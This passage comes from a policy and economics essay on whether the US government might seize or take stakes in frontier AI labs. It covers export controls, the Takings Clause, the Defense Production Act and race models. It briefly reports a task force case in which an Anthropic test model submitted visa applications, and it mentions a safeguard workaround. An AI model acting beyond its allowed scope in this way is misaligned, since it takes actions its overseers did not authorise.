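The government came closest to a takeover in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within days of its release. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad, but they can also cover access by foreigners inside the United States, and this directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company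 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Officials did not explain their concern in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards, essentially by asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying this standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures.

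The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that officials still had not told Anthropic why they had imposed them. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* says the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to extra security measures. Both accounts could be true. During the same period, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

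For those 18 days, officials decided whether Anthropic could sell its best model. They did not need a new law, a stake in the company or a compensation payment, and Anthropic complied within hours despite disagreeing. The direct cost to owners was probably small compared with what they could gain by reaching AGI, and the company's other models stayed on sale. But if the top places on the leaderboards change hands within weeks, as they did in early 2026, an 18-day suspension could erase a leader's advantage. The request to OpenAI delayed a second leading model, so it is unclear whether either company lost ground to the other.

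### The talk of a public share

The idea of giving the government shares in AI labs came partly from OpenAI. Altman first proposed it to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the gains to citizens.

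Sanders announced his 50% plan on 2 June. He argues that the public should own a large part of what AI companies have built because they trained their models on humanity's books, songs and code. He would spend the income on direct payments, healthcare, education and housing. Three days later, Trump told reporters that a public partnership with the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The following week he said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public.

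His officials had already been discussing the details. The news site Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund (cited in Harvey, 2026, *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). They had made no decision.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Other leading American labs would also give up 5%. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with early talks, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes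 handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*.

Other labs seem much less interested in giving the government equity, though that doesn't mean they would refuse. Semafor found that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest, and it thought the plan would be very hard to sell to anyone except OpenAI. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* cites one unnamed source who said the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend", paid to Americans from taxes on the AI industry.

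OpenAI's plan would hardly affect racing directly. If every lab gave up 5% without payment, the gap between first and second would also shrink by 5%. In the earlier example, where the leader would gain 100 and each rival 10, it would fall from 90 to 85.5. The plan's more important effect may be to make a harsher takeover less likely. Suppose owners fear a takeover that would cost them half the prize. Giving away 5% would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of that takeover by about ten percentage points. The reports describe OpenAI as trying to ease political pressure, so its executives may well be reasoning roughly this way.

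Treating a small share as insurance is risky because Washington might ask for more later, as Dolan suspects it would, and other governments might demand shares too. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a US stake could reassure investors about American regulation but would probably lead other countries to ask for similar arrangements as a condition of market access. If five governments each received 5%, existing owners would keep 75%.

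People use "nationalization" to mean very different things in this debate. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick uses it for Trump's talk of government stakes in AI companies, which he sees as a demand for money in return for leaving the companies alone. He adds that Trump's supporters were calling left-leaning Democrats communists ahead of the November elections. Politicians in both parties now want the public to own part of the AI industry, but a 5% stake would affect owners very differently from a 50% stake. According to the Financial Times, any plan for state shares would probably need the approval of Congress. The president's officials can issue an export order by themselves, so the size of any state share depends more on elections than such an order does.

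### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned to supervision through the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump called morally binding. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams, work with independent auditors and appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump emphasised self-regulation. He does not fear that AI might escape human control, and says that nobody can slow its development.

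Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton, who is also the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who continues to call Anthropic a risk. Michael is also designing the system through which labs would report breaches, hacks and other problems to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

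The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, presumably the council that Sacks chairs. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". If Sacks's council writes it, a recommendation to nationalize the labs would be surprising. Bloomberg reported that, according to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

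On 3 December the task force met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

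These commitments concern supervision and leave each company with its own board, auditor and owners, so they fall far short of The Project. They would still give officials a much better view of what the labs are doing, which is the first of the stages that The Cairo Review predicts. A government with auditors' findings and incident reports could intervene faster and with better reasons than the Commerce Department gave in June, but it is unclear whether it would want to. At the December meeting, officials responded to a possibly alarming capability with reassurance, repeating their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

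### What Chinese labs can expect

According to The Cairo Review, Beijing can steer private labs without owning them, so Chinese labs have less reason than American ones to think of a takeover as a single event that might happen near AGI. The owners of Chinese labs already depend on official goodwill, and investors can account for that when valuing the labs.

For an American lab, q is the probability of a change from private to state control. The Chinese state already has some control over Chinese labs, so their retained share depends on how much of the income it would leave with the owners if a model became extremely valuable. A Chinese lab's managers can do little to protect that share by finishing early, because the state has the same powers before and after AGI.

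Some Chinese labs also publish their models openly, and Avcioglu describes Chinese open models as nearly as capable as some leading American systems and much cheaper. A lab that gives away its model earns less from being first, which leaves less income for the state to take. However, a lab that reached AGI might stop publishing, and Beijing might insist that it stop.

### Which forms look more likely

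The most likely form of takeover is temporary control over who can use a model. The US government has already imposed such control once, under existing powers and within a single evening. That action and the request to delay GPT-5.6 suggest that officials will intervene around a release, when a dangerous capability is about to reach the public. They could easily impose control again, on a more capable model and for longer.

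The government also looks likely to use its contracts to put pressure on AI labs, because the appeals court has so far allowed it. A wider reading of "supply chain risk" makes a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act somewhat less necessary, since a lab that sells to the government may change its terms to avoid the label. Anthropic did not change its terms, so this pressure does not always work.

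A small public share is possible but less certain. Trump likes the idea and OpenAI has proposed it, but other labs are unenthusiastic and Congress would probably have to agree. The 50% share in Sanders's plan would need a large political change. A merger of the labs or full nationalization looks unlikely in the near future, since the administration has spent the autumn setting up supervision for separate private companies and Trump opposes slowing them down. These actions are only weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed one of the companies was months from superintelligence.

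Owners can't ignore the unlikely forms of takeover, though. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance of having to give up a 5% share without payment, and a 5% chance of a seizure that leaves owners with a fifth of the prize. The investor's expected loss is 2.5% of the prize from giving up the share and 4% from the seizure, even though the seizure is ten times less likely.

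## What the owners would be paid

An investor who thinks a takeover is likely still has to guess how much owners would lose. The compensation share c could fall well below 1, even though the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The government owes a company's market price on the day of the taking, which may be much less than the company would earn after reaching AGI. It can also gain a lot of control without taking anything that a court would treat as property.

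### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. They base the award on what the owner lost, so the government owes nothing extra if it later profits greatly from the property. An owner who thinks the payment is too low can sue for more. The case may take years, but the award includes interest.

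Suppose a lab has an even chance of reaching AGI, and would be worth 100 if it did and nothing if it didn't. Investors would pay about 50 for it. If the government buys the lab at that price just before it succeeds, c is 0.5, even though the owners receive full market value.

The prospect of a takeover can push the price lower still. Let V be the lab's market price before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and p its chance of success. If it succeeds, the state takes it with probability q and pays V. Investors would then value the lab at

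V = p × [(1 − q)W + qV], which gives V = p(1 − q)W / (1 − pq)

With p and q both at 0.5 and W at 100, V is about 33 instead of 50. Investors pay less because they expect low compensation, and the lower price then becomes the compensation. Courts sometimes ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, but the owners would have to show how much of the fall the taking caused.

The court must also accept that the government has taken property. Chips and buildings clearly count as property. Model weights are less certain, because the government could copy them and leave the lab with its own copy. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency used the data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings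 Clause if state law treats them as property, and that their value lies in keeping others out. Closely guarded weights seem to fit that description well, but weights that a lab has published do not.

Monsanto won only in part. The Court found that a taking could have occurred for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978, companies knew from the law how the agency would use their data, and the Court treated submitting it as a fair exchange for permission to sell. A lab that gives officials its secrets under terms that let them reuse the information might therefore have no claim to compensation later. What owners are paid could depend on the wording of the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing.

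A lab is also worth more than its chips and weights, and courts have not always made the government pay for the difference. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took farmland for a weapons testing ground, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners for the loss of their corn-canning business. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry and ran it for more than three years, and the Court held that the owners could recover for the loss of their customers. If officials seized a lab's computers and the researchers left, the government would probably argue that it owed only for the computers. If it kept the lab running, the owners would have a much better claim to the value of the whole business.

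### Value that comes from the government's own need

During the Second World War, the US government requisitioned a steam tug when its own demand was driving up the price of tugs. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could not collect the part of the price that came from the government's urgent need.

This could matter a lot to a lab, since the case for a takeover rests largely on the military value of superintelligence. Suppose a lab's prize is 100, of which 60 would come from ordinary customers and 40 from the military's need for the model. If a court excluded the 40, c would be 0.6 even if the government waited until the lab had succeeded. The owners would reply that the tug's price rose because of a shortage, while their model is valuable because they made it so capable. That argument seems strong to me where private customers also want the model, but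 weaker for capabilities that only a government could lawfully buy.

The government can also reduce what it owes by regulating property before taking it. During the Second World War it set a maximum price for black pepper, then requisitioned a trading company's stock. The company wanted more than the maximum, but in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corporation* (1950) the Supreme Court accepted the controlled price as just compensation. By analogy, a government that restricted who could use a model and took over the lab a year later might owe only what the restricted business was worth.

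### What a president can do without Congress

The Defense Production Act gives the president less power to take things than its reputation suggests. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and credit, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains. Three parts remain:

- Title I contains the powers over priority contracts and the distribution of materials.
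- Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions and general rules, including ones for voluntary agreements with industry.

The Commerce Department's rules do not let a company that receives a priority order charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, and the Act protects the company from liability to customers whose orders are late because it complied. Owners would lose little from an order for ordinary access to a model, but they could lose more if the order took up so much computing power that the lab had to postpone training its next model.

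The Act might be hard to apply to a lab. Before controlling a material under Title I, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computing chips might well qualify, but a finished model is harder to call scarce because copying it costs almost nothing. An order to retrain a model without its safeguards, which the Pentagon considered for Anthropic, would also require the company to make a product it does not sell.

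The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire on the 11th. They would have expired on 30 September, but Congress extended them in a short-term funding law that President Trump signed in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), contained the new date, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed law extended. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the Act in October to offer financial support for oil production and refining.

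A lapse in the Act would give owners only weak protection. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. Congress let it lapse in 1990–91 and again for some weeks in late 2025, and revived it both times. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts, but they can arguably still place priority orders under certain existing open-ended contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions never expire, including a ban on using the Act for wage or price controls without Congress's approval.

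Congress may narrow the Act. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but there was no matching Senate bill as of mid-August. The limit would only loosely constrain a determined president, who can declare national emergencies.

A president who wanted to own or run a lab would need some other legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress, and the companies got their mills back less than two months after the seizure. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to take property at the time, but the government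 told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

*Youngstown* leaves Congress free to authorise a seizure, and Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 may already do so. It lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, in return for fair compensation. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that a language model is an article or a material, or that a lab is a plant.

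A president acting alone can probably direct some of what a lab does, but would have trouble taking the company itself. If Congress authorised a full takeover, it would probably also provide for payment, and the Constitution would require payment even if Congress didn't. Owners are therefore most likely to be paid in the forms of takeover that need the most political support.

### Losing value without a payment

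Governments can destroy much of a property's value without owing the owner money. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close, hoping that miners and equipment would move to more useful metals. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the mines, because it had only told the owners to stop using them. An order to stop training large models would be similar, and the owners of the chips might get nothing.

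Owners can sometimes win compensation for a rule that goes too far. Courts usually weigh how much value the rule destroyed, whether it upset investors' reasonable expectations, and the kind of government action involved. But the Supreme Court has been more generous to owners of land than to owners of other property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it required payment when a rule removes all of the land's economic value, but added that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. People who invest in an AI lab in 2026 would also struggle to argue that they did not expect regulation.

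The government could license a lab to sell a model only if the lab shared its weights or gave officials free access. It would cite *Monsanto*, in which companies handed over data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. The lab would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had required raisin growers to give up part of their crop. The Supreme Court ruled that selling ordinary produce is not a special favour for which the government can demand property, and Chief Justice Roberts noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. Much might therefore depend on whether a judge thought a frontier model was more like a pesticide or ordinary produce.

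Taxes avoid the problem of compensation almost entirely, because courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. During the Second World War, the top US tax rate on excess profits reached 95%. Senator Sanders's 50% tax is less certain to survive a legal challenge, because companies would pay it in shares, and opponents would argue that this is a taking.

The government can also let a company keep its profits but stop it from paying them out to shareholders. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a ban on stock buybacks and dividends by defence companies among the issues in negotiations over the annual defence bill. A lab that became a defence contractor could come under such a ban. Its shareholders would still have a claim on the profits, but they would have to wait for the money or sell their shares.

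People who have contracts with a lab are in a weaker position than its owners. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, so a company called Omnia lost the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A cloud-computing company or large customer with a valuable deal could lose it in the same way, and investors who hold a claim on a lab's future revenue rather than its shares might face the same risk.

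Owners would also struggle to recover compensation for a suspension like Anthropic's in June, or even a much longer one, if the government could give a plausible security reason.

### What owners received in earlier takeovers

The United States has taken over whole industries before, and the owners did well. At the end of December 1917, President Wilson took control of the railroads, using a power Congress had granted the year before. A law of March 1918 guaranteed each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, which included some very profitable months. The government also promised to return the property in good repair, and handed it back in March 1920. The Treasury lost more than a billion dollars running the railroads. The companies' payments were steady, though inflation reduced their value.

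Telephone owners did about as well. Congress authorised a takeover of the telephone and telegraph networks in July 1918, and the Post Office controlled them for a year. AT&T, which dominated the business, received enough to keep paying its usual 8% dividend. The government also raised telephone rates, which were still higher when AT&T got its network back, and much of the public annoyance was directed at the Postmaster General.

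These cases suggest a c close to 1 for a temporary takeover of a mature and profitable business, but frontier labs are neither mature nor profitable. A formula based on average income over the previous three years would pay a lab almost nothing, because the labs lose money and their value lies in future profits. The railroads' shareholders, unlike the labs', were not hoping for profits many times larger than past income.

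The atomic precedent is closer to AGI and much less encouraging. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private ownership of fissionable material and of most facilities for making it. It also cancelled patents useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons. The act promised just compensation, and a special board decided the amounts. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had patented a method of making radioactive substances with slow neutrons, and the Manhattan Project relied on it. Their representative eventually claimed $10 million for its use, and they settled for $300,000 in 1953.

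A claim is only an opening bid, so this doesn't establish a c of 0.03. But it shows that an invention is hard to value when the state is almost the only customer, and that inventors have little bargaining power once private use is illegal. Frontier labs have many private customers, whose payments would be good evidence of value, but that evidence would be weaker if the most capable models never went on sale.

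The table gives rough values of c for each form of takeover. They are judgements based on the law and the precedents, and most could reasonably be 0.2 higher or lower.

| Form of takeover | Payment the law would probably require | Rough c |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks' ban on selling one model | None | 0.95 to 1 |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | The lab's usual price | 0.9 to 1 |
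| A 5% share without payment | Depends on the law that Congress passes | 0.95 |
| Strict licensing that lasts for years | Probably none | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| A 50% tax payable in shares | None, if courts accept it as a tax | 0.5 |
| Purchase before the lab reaches AGI | Market price, which reflects the chance of failure | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Purchase after the lab reaches AGI | Market price, perhaps less the value of the state's own need | 0.5 to 0.9 |

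An investor has to average c across these forms of takeover. Suppose a takeover has an 80% chance of taking one of the three mildest forms (c of 0.95), a 15% chance of being long-lasting licensing or a heavy tax (0.5), and a 5% chance of being a purchase before AGI (0.35). The average c is then about 0.85. Those weights seem reasonable for the government's conduct in 2026. If officials believed a lab was months from superintelligence, the chances might be more like 30%, 30% and 40%, and the average would fall to about 0.58. The second figure is more relevant to the race, because the takeover that owners worry about would come when a lab was close to superintelligence.

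### Why full payment can encourage too much investment

Paying owners in full seems fair, and it reassures investors. It can also lead them to spend too much. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed this in a 1984 paper on land, *The Taking of Land: When Should Compensation Be Paid?*

In this kind of model, a landowner decides how much to build before knowing whether the government will take the land, perhaps for a road, and demolish the building. Suppose a building that costs x is worth 20√x if the government leaves it alone, and the chance of a taking is one half. Because the building is useful only half the time, the best amount to spend maximises 0.5 × 20√x − x, which gives 25. The building is then worth 100 if it survives, so its average value is 50 and the net gain is 25.

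Now suppose the government pays the owner the building's full value if it takes the land. The owner collects 20√x either way and so ignores the risk of demolition. The owner does best by spending 100 on a building worth 200. But half the time the government knocks it down, so its average value is only 100, the same as its cost, and the net gain to society is zero. Full compensation removes the owner's reason to be careful about building in the path of a road. Paying a fixed amount that does not depend on the size of the building, or paying nothing, would avoid the problem.

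The result depends on the government taking land only when the public benefit justifies it. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognise that a government might consider only what it has to pay, and would then take too much land if it owed no compensation. Their model also leaves out the anxiety of owners who cannot insure against a taking. Both are good reasons to compensate owners, perhaps in full.

The argument applies only partly to AI labs. A road builder demolishes the house, but a state that took over a lab would presumably keep using its models, so the investment would not be wasted. Full payment would then leave the lab's incentive to invest about as strong as it would be without a takeover. That incentive may already be too strong, since labs do not bear all the risks they create.

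The argument applies more directly when the state would not use what it bought. If the government merged three labs, it would need only one of their leading models, and full payment would reward the owners of all three as if each model were still useful. Full payment would have the same effect if officials bought a dangerous model to lock it up. A lab that expected a generous price for such a model would have little reason to avoid building it, and might see the government as a buyer of last resort. A price cap announced in advance would weaken this incentive, though the right cap would be hard to set for something nobody has built.

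### Rescuing a lab that fails

Investors also care about what the state pays labs that fail, because most labs will not win. Suppose a lab can spend 100 for a 20% chance of a prize worth 400. The average return is 80, a loss of 20, so a sensible investor stays away. If the state pays the lab 60 when it fails, the average return rises to 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 128, a gain of 28. Any rescue payment above 25 turns the average loss into a gain.

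With the rescue paying 60 on failure, the lab breaks even as long as its owners keep 65% of the prize. The government could therefore take a third of the winner's gains, and investors would still fund a project that makes no commercial sense. But the two policies together would also shrink the difference between winning and losing, from 400 to 200 if the winner kept 65%. Labs would be more willing to stay in the race and somewhat less desperate to finish first.

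People began to argue about such a rescue in November 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", meaning a government guarantee that would make loans cheaper, could help the company finance its chips. After a quick backlash, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other labs would replace any that failed.

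Sacks's argument is sensible for a single lab. It would be harder to hold to if several labs failed at once, or if one lab's failure threatened the banks and chipmakers that had lent to it. Altman had said shortly before that the government ends up as the insurer of last resort when something gets big enough. Investors who believe this will lend at a lower interest rate even without a government promise, and a lab that can borrow cheaply will build more.

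The government already has the legal tools for a small rescue. Title III of the Defense Production Act allows it to guarantee loans to private companies that support national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency making the guarantees must tell Congress before they exceed $50 million in total, though the president can waive this in a national emergency. The fund behind the programme can carry over only $750 million a year. The Pentagon has asked for about $30 billion in 2027, largely for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even that is only about 2% of OpenAI's commitments, so a serious rescue would need a new law.

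Rescues also tend to treat shareholders much worse than lenders. In 2008, the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG's stock in return for an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve. A large shareholder sued. The trial judge found in 2015 that the Fed had exceeded its authority, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholder had no right to sue. H.R. 7688 follows the same logic by requiring that direct loans under Title III have first claim on the borrower's collateral.

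The 60 in the example would therefore go mostly to lenders. It would still encourage spending, since labs increasingly borrow to pay for data centres. But the design of the rescue matters at least as much as its size. If a rescue replaced executives and took most of the stock, executives whose wealth is in shares would have good reason to fear failure, which would weaken the incentive in the example.

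### Bostrom's case for stronger protection

In Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, private companies build AGI, anyone in the world can buy shares, and governments regulate the companies without owning them. The model depends on investors believing that the state will let them keep what they earn, and Bostrom thinks the current rules don't provide enough assurance of this.

American defence companies have survived for decades with a government customer that controls much of what they do. Bostrom attributes this to heavy lobbying, hiring former officials, and placing factories in politically important districts. He expects AGI companies to be more exposed. They might earn enormous windfalls, which would make them a tempting target, and they might become too important to national security for officials to leave alone. The public might also blame them for mass unemployment. Because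 they would employ few people for their size, fewer members of Congress would have local jobs to protect by defending a lab than by defending a missile factory.

The history of oil supports the point about windfalls. Economists have found that governments are more likely to seize oil companies when prices are high, and when political institutions are weak. American institutions are much stronger than those of most countries that seized them in the 1970s, but an AGI project would also be worth much more than any oil field.

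Bostrom's main protection against seizure is wide ownership. Politicians, pension funds and wealthy families who held shares would have a personal reason to oppose a takeover. He compares this to multinationals that take on prominent local families as partners when they build in countries with uncertain laws. He would also let foreign governments and citizens buy in, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. This would give them less reason to race or sabotage, and it would make an American seizure a diplomatic problem as well as a domestic one.

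I think wide ownership is Bostrom's most convincing idea, though it might raise compensation (c) more than it lowers the chance of a takeover (q). Shareholders in a seized company want a good price. Millions of voters with retirement savings in AI stocks would make a cheap takeover very unpopular, but they might accept an expensive one. Heavy foreign ownership could also backfire, because it would give national security hawks another argument for taking control. Bostrom acknowledges that people without shares may come to resent the company, and suggests that public funds should own some of it.

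The pledges he wants from American leaders offer weaker protection. They would not bind the next president, and Congress can repeal a law. A contract would protect owners better. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised favourable accounting treatment to investors who took over failing savings banks, and Congress then changed the rules. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages. A lab with a signed promise of a particular price would have a clearer claim than one relying on the Takings Clause, provided the contract clearly assigned the risk of a change in the law.

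Bostrom's most aggressive protections move the company's assets out of Washington's reach. A lab could put data centres and copies of its weights in several countries, or hold its intellectual property through foreign companies, as oil and mining firms do. If Washington broke its promises, the host countries could seize what was on their territory. He also suggests fitting American data centres with remote shut-off switches. A group of countries would hold the keys, and the computers would run only while enough of them kept sending approval, so no single country could halt the project.

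These measures would make a seizure less rewarding, but they might also provoke one. Officials who already fear that China will steal the weights would not want extra copies abroad, and they would almost certainly see a foreign off switch in an American data centre as a threat. Export controls might stop a lab from moving its best models abroad. The government has shown that it can cut off foreign access within a day, and it would have a strong reason to do so if a lab began shipping its weights overseas to escape a takeover. Foreign governments might also be just as tempted to seize the assets they host. The protection would probably work best if a lab built its foreign data centres early, for ordinary commercial reasons, while Washington still regarded it as a normal company.

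## How a smaller expected prize slows the race

Owners who expect to lose part of the prize have less reason to spend heavily on winning it. Economists model such problems as contests, in which several parties spend money to improve their chances of getting one prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives elections, lawsuits, lobbying and bids to host the Olympics as examples, and cites work that derives the same kind of model from patent races.

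In the simplest version, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one lab spends $200 billion and three rivals spend $100 billion each, the first lab has a 40% chance.

### A race between four equal labs

Suppose a lab spends x and its rivals together spend Y. It receives W if it wins and L if it loses, so its average gain is

L + (W − L) × x/(x + Y) − x

The lab gets L whatever it does. Its spending only buys a better chance of getting the difference, W − L. An extra dollar raises that chance by Y/(x + Y)², and the lab keeps spending until the extra dollar brings in only one dollar on average. With n equal labs, Y is (n − 1)x, and each lab spends

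x = (n − 1)(W − L)/n²

In a hypothetical race, four labs compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, and the losers get nothing. Each lab spends 3 × 1,000/16, or $187.5 billion. If owners expect to keep 70% of the prize, as in the earlier example where a takeover has a 50% chance of happening and would leave them 40%, W falls to $700 billion and each lab spends $131.25 billion.

The state might instead merge all four labs, regardless of which was ahead, and give each lab's owners a quarter of the merged company. Finishing first would then bring no extra reward. If owners see a 50% chance of such a merger, they expect winning to be worth $500 billion more than losing, and each lab spends $93.75 billion.

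| What owners expect (invented figures, $ billion) | Gap between first and second | Each lab spends | Each lab's average gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 1,000 | 187.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% chance that the state takes 60% of the winner's prize | 700 | 131.25 | 43.75 |
| 50% chance of an equal merger worth 1,000 | 500 | 93.75 | 156.25 |

The labs slow down most under the merger, which is also the best case for their owners. The merger takes nothing from the owners as a group, and they keep more because the labs spend less on trying to beat each other. Spending depends on the gap between the payoffs for first and second place, not just the size of the prize. Each lab would still spend $93.75 billion if the merged company were worth only $400 billion, because the owners would still share it equally.

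Some takeovers would therefore not slow the race. If the government charged every lab $50 billion regardless of who won, W and L would fall by the same amount and the labs would spend as much as before. A takeover that gave the winner an exclusive contract could make the labs spend more.

A smaller prize also matters less if losing would be a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever reached AGI first would dominate everyone else. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 billion and losing is as bad as a loss of $1,000 billion. Taking 30% of the winner's prize then narrows the gap between winning and losing from $2,000 billion to $1,700 billion, a fall of 15%. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so this applies more to founders who fear a rival's AGI, and to governments. In the same model, the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone cancels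 out of the parties' decisions about when to move, so fear of it doesn't hold them back.

The percentages in the example are more reliable than the dollar amounts, which in Corchón's formula depend on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If that effect were half as strong, each lab would spend half as much in every row of the table, but a 30% smaller gap would still reduce spending by 30%.

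The formula also assumes that labs can raise as much money as they want. If each lab could raise only $100 billion, it would spend all of it both when no takeover was in prospect and when owners expected to keep 70% of the prize, because even in the second case it would want to spend $131.25 billion. Labs that are short of money or chips may therefore not react to a moderate threat of takeover, unless the threat also makes investors less willing to fund them.

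### When labs disagree about the odds

Executives disagree about how likely a takeover is, so labs may value the prize differently. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) solves a contest of this kind. The paper is about online competitions, but the mathematics is the same.

Suppose three of the four labs dismiss the possibility of a takeover, and the fourth expects to keep 70% of the prize. The fourth lab cuts its spending from $187.5 billion to about $22 billion. The other three each raise theirs to about $219 billion because they now face a weaker rival. Total spending falls by only about 10%. If the fourth lab expected to keep less than two-thirds of the prize, it would drop out.

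The prospect of a takeover therefore slows the race much more when every lab expects it. If all four labs expect to keep 70% of the prize, total spending falls by 30%. If only one lab expects a takeover, it mostly improves its rivals' chances by spending less. Over time, this could leave the race to people who do not believe the state will take their winnings, even if most informed observers think it will.

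One lab that is confident of keeping the whole prize can also sustain the pace of the race. If three labs expected to keep 70% of the prize and a fourth expected to keep all of it, the fourth would spend about $245 billion and the others about $107 billion each. The fourth lab would have a 43% chance of winning, even though its technology was no better than theirs.

### What patent races add

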